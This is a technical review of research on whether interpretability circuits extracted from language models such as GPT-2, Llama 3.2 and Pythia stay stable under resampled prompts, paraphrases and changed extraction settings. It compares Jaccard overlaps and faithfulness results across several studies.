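Suppose two edges are candidates for the last place in a circuit, with true average scores of 1.00 and 0.98. If each score has a standard deviation of half its mean and the dataset has 100 prompts, the weaker edge will score higher about 39 percent of the time. An edge with a true average of 2 would almost never lose its place. Variation of this size should therefore affect mainly borderline edges.

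To see how much the circuits change, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and repeated the whole extraction on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits:

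| Task | Model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mary and John | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary and John | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
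| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

The average overlap between circuits is 0.561 for resampling, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrasing. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two 20-edge circuits would need to share at least 18 edges to exceed 0.8. Under resampling, only GPT-2's verb-agreement circuit meets the threshold, and that circuit usually consists of a single edge.

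Resampling changed the circuits much more than new datasets did, which is odd because both should add about the same sampling noise if the datasets are equally large. The circuits also differed in quality. On the task with Mary and John, Llama 3.2 1B's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66 percent of prompts under resampling, but on only 15 percent with new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the size or difficulty of the datasets, so 0.561 may exaggerate how much a circuit depends on the sample.

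Many of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations. For verb agreement, the two Llama models' circuits disagreed with the full model on 75 to 80 percent of prompts. Most of the circuits were also small, with 3 to 33 edges, and swapping one edge in a three-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.5. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the index weights every edge equally, so an important core could be stable while the edges around it change. They also stress that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because better estimates might reduce the instability.

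### Better scores and mixed templates

Some of the instability comes from the estimates of each edge's effect. Suppose an edge carries 0 on the corrupted prompt and 10 on the original, and a method moves between the prompts in two steps. In the first step, the gradient is 1 but the edge's value stays at 0. In the second, the value rises to 10 but the gradient is 0. The edge never affects the output, because its value changes only when the output doesn't respond to it. The usual method multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gives the edge a score of $10 \times 0.5 = 5$. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change in the same step, which gives $1 \times 0 + 0 \times 10 = 0$. On GPT-2 and Pythia models, the circuits their method found were at least as stable under resampling as those from the usual method, and often more stable.

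Even with better scoring, circuits still varied when prompts were reworded. When Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each prompt, GPT-2 small's verb-agreement circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the task with Mary and John. Circuits cluster by prompt structure, and the same attention heads receive different signals in different clusters.

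These results seem to conflict with the high stability that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing, but both could be true because that study averaged scores over whole datasets. An average over a similar mix of templates could be stable even if no single prompt uses the averaged circuit. Layer-by-layer explanations based on such an average could be wrong. If one template used layers 5 and 9 and another used layers 7 and 11, the averaged circuit would contain all four layers and could look like a four-step computation that the model never performs.

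### Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits can have different edges and still behave alike. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, so the correct next word was the target. The study varied how common the words were and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, three for each combination of model and word frequency. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes each one whose removal hardly changes the output.

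Circuits extracted repeatedly with equally common words overlapped less in the largest model, where their average Jaccard index was 0.39, than in the smallest, where it was 0.80. In the largest model, about a quarter of the edges appeared in all three extractions. Yet circuits did almost exactly as well on another extraction's test prompts as on their own. In every model but the smallest, the edges that appeared under at least three of the five frequency conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

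Makou and colleagues think redundancy is the reason. If either of two edges can carry the same information, the method can remove one but not both, and small differences between the prompts determine which one stays. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components. In those models, the tests showed that the circuits differed in both structure and behaviour.

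### Changing the settings

Switching to other defensible settings can change a circuit more than switching to new prompts. For the later-year task in the instruction-trained Llama model, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit with 28 edges under some settings and one with 10 under others. Each agreed with the full model on about 80 percent of prompts, but they shared only three of their 35 distinct edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). On the task with Mary and John, the two circuits had six and nine edges and shared one, for an index of 0.071.

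A low index can also result from a difference in circuit size. One comparison on Llama 3.2 1B, between circuits of 7 and 448 edges, scored 0.016. Since $7/448 \approx 0.016$, the larger circuit must have contained all seven edges of the smaller one.

Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits for the later-year task from GPT-2 small, varying many settings at once. Only a handful of edges appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits, so the settings had a large effect on which edges a circuit contained. But all 330 circuits together used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges, or 1.4 percent.

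*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two circuit extraction methods on six tasks and five models. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. Circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The components in a circuit might therefore depend more on the extraction method than on the task.

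### 15,840 combinations of settings

In the widest test of this kind, *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings, using GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Every setting came from published work. Just under half of the combinations produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. One further search method, from a public software library, crashed every time on the library's own standard task.

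The median Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.04. Random circuits of the median size, 200 edges, would score about 0.003.

Mahale then converted each circuit into the kind of short statement a company might file under the EU AI Act, giving the circuit's size and whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two settings produced different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Of all the circuits, 48 percent were mainly in the early layers, 44 percent in the late layers and 9 percent in the middle layers.

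These figures mix circuits of 10 edges with circuits of 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the layers still differed in 27 percent of pairs, compared with 38 percent for random circuits, so the circuits are more stable than random ones. But the 27 percent includes the largest circuits, which cover so much of the network that they all led to the same statement. Excluding circuits with 5,000 edges or more, Mahale's figures imply that the layers differed in about 45 percent of same-size pairs.

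The circuits also behaved differently from one another. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of prompts, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. This seems to contradict the finding by Makou and colleagues that different circuits do the same job. However, Makou and colleagues used only one method and, except in the smallest model, circuits that recovered at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. Circuits that can't do the task have no shared behaviour, but this doesn't explain the differences among the larger circuits, which were right up to 95 percent of the time and whose few errors still fell mostly on different prompts.

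No single choice accounts for the disagreement. The choice of how to measure a circuit's performance had the most influence, but even with that measure fixed, the statements differed in 59 percent of pairs. Mahale tested only one model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia 160M.

### Earlier accounts that later tests revised

Some well-known circuit explanations turned out to be incomplete. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) described how a model continues a repeated pattern. In a text that contains "A B" and later "A" again, one attention head marks "B" as the token that followed the first "A". At the second "A", an induction head finds that mark and predicts "B".

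In the same year, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced causal scrubbing, a strict test of such accounts. An explanation implies that certain inputs are interchangeable for a given component. If a head responds only to the previous token, for example, replacing its activation with one from any other text with the same previous token should not affect the model's performance. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once and measures how much of the performance remains. In a test on induction heads in a small model, the simple account preserved only part of the heads' contribution. More detailed versions, in which the heads also match longer stretches of text, preserved more. The original account was therefore partly right but left out much of what the heads do.

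According to Mahale's summary, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation, so they reflect the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

For example, in the copying study, Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all conditions in Pythia 410M and added those that had appeared in only one condition. The additions raised accuracy by 45 percentage points when every other edge took its value from a corrupted prompt, and by 36 points when the other edges took average values. The gain was only 0.1 points when the other edges were set to zero, so someone who had used only zeros would have concluded that the added edges do nothing.

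A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether the test keeps only the selected edges or everything that the selected components send out. For the common edges in Pythia 1.4B, accuracy was 85 points higher on the second kind of test. Most circuit studies use that kind, according to Makou and colleagues, so many published circuits may depend on connections that aren't part of them.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual requirements into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Circuits built into a model by hand met the requirements, which suggests that the tests are not impossibly strict, but circuits discovered in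 trained models met them only to varying degrees.

### Findings that have held up

A circuit's general mechanism replicates better than its specific components. Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed several circuits, including the one for Mary and John, through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Makou and colleagues report that the algorithm stayed the same while the components that carried it out changed.

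The copying study supports the induction-head account in the same way. The edges common to all conditions belonged disproportionately to heads that attend to the previous token and, in the larger models, to induction heads. In Pythia 1.4B, all 25 heads that showed the standard induction pattern were part of the common core. The extractions repeatedly recovered a mechanism that other researchers had described years earlier, even where most individual edges varied.

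Components also recur more reliably than edges, but this is weaker evidence of replication than it sounds, because the model seems to need many of the recurring components for almost everything. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. With one method, a median of 89 percent of each prompt's circuit consisted of attention heads and feed-forward networks that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to the task, but only about 4 percent of each prompt's circuit recurred.

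### Whether the order of layers is stable

An explanation of what each layer does can be stable even if the circuit's edges are not. For example, one extraction might find a path through three heads in layers 3, 8 and 15, and another might find a path through three different heads in the same layers. The circuits would have a Jaccard index of 0, but if the two heads found in each layer do the same job, both circuits give the same explanation of what happens at each layer.

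A stable order within a circuit is also less informative than it may seem. Every edge runs from an earlier component to a later one, so no circuit can show information flowing from layer 15 back to layer 8. But the search can place a step in different layers or leave it out, and there is some evidence that this happens. Mahale's results often differed between settings on whether a behaviour belongs to the early or the late layers. Li and Subramani compared two methods, and one drew more of its circuits from the early layers than the other.

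Those disagreements come from changing the settings. No circuit study discussed here appears to have resampled the prompts and then checked whether the steps of a computation still occurred in the same order. Mahale repeated the analysis with five samples of prompts, and circuits from the same sample disagreed almost as often as circuits in general. This doesn't show how often two circuits would disagree if only the prompts differed.

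Makou and colleagues come closest to testing the timing. They used the logit lens to follow the right answer through the layers, once with the full circuits and once with only the edges common to all conditions. The two curves correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 in all five models. But the common edges are part of each full circuit, and any two curves that stay low and then rise in the late layers will correlate strongly. Comparing the curves of two separately extracted circuits would be a better test.

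Other studies have resampled measurements at particular layers. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) estimated directions for moral concepts at 16 layers and repeated this on 200 bootstrap samples. The average cosine similarity between the new and original directions was above 0.80 from the seventh layer on, but 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six. Because of these lower values, the study advises caution about its finding that concepts are most separated at the first layer. In *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026), similarity scores at three layers of a model for images and text hardly changed over 1,000 resamples. Neither study tests whether one step of a computation comes before another.

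A direct test would be easy for anyone with access to the model. In the arithmetic example on Opus 4.5, patches to 21 worked at an earlier layer than patches to 42. Researchers could find the most effective layer for each patch on many such problems, resample the problems, and count how often the average order stays the same.

Studies should also report how often the order holds on single problems, because an order that is stable on average can be reversed on many of them. Suppose that the first result is most effective two layers before the second on average, and that the two positions vary independently between problems, each with a standard deviation of four layers. With 50 problems, the average order would be the same in about 99 percent of resamples, but the order would be reversed on 36 percent of the individual problems.
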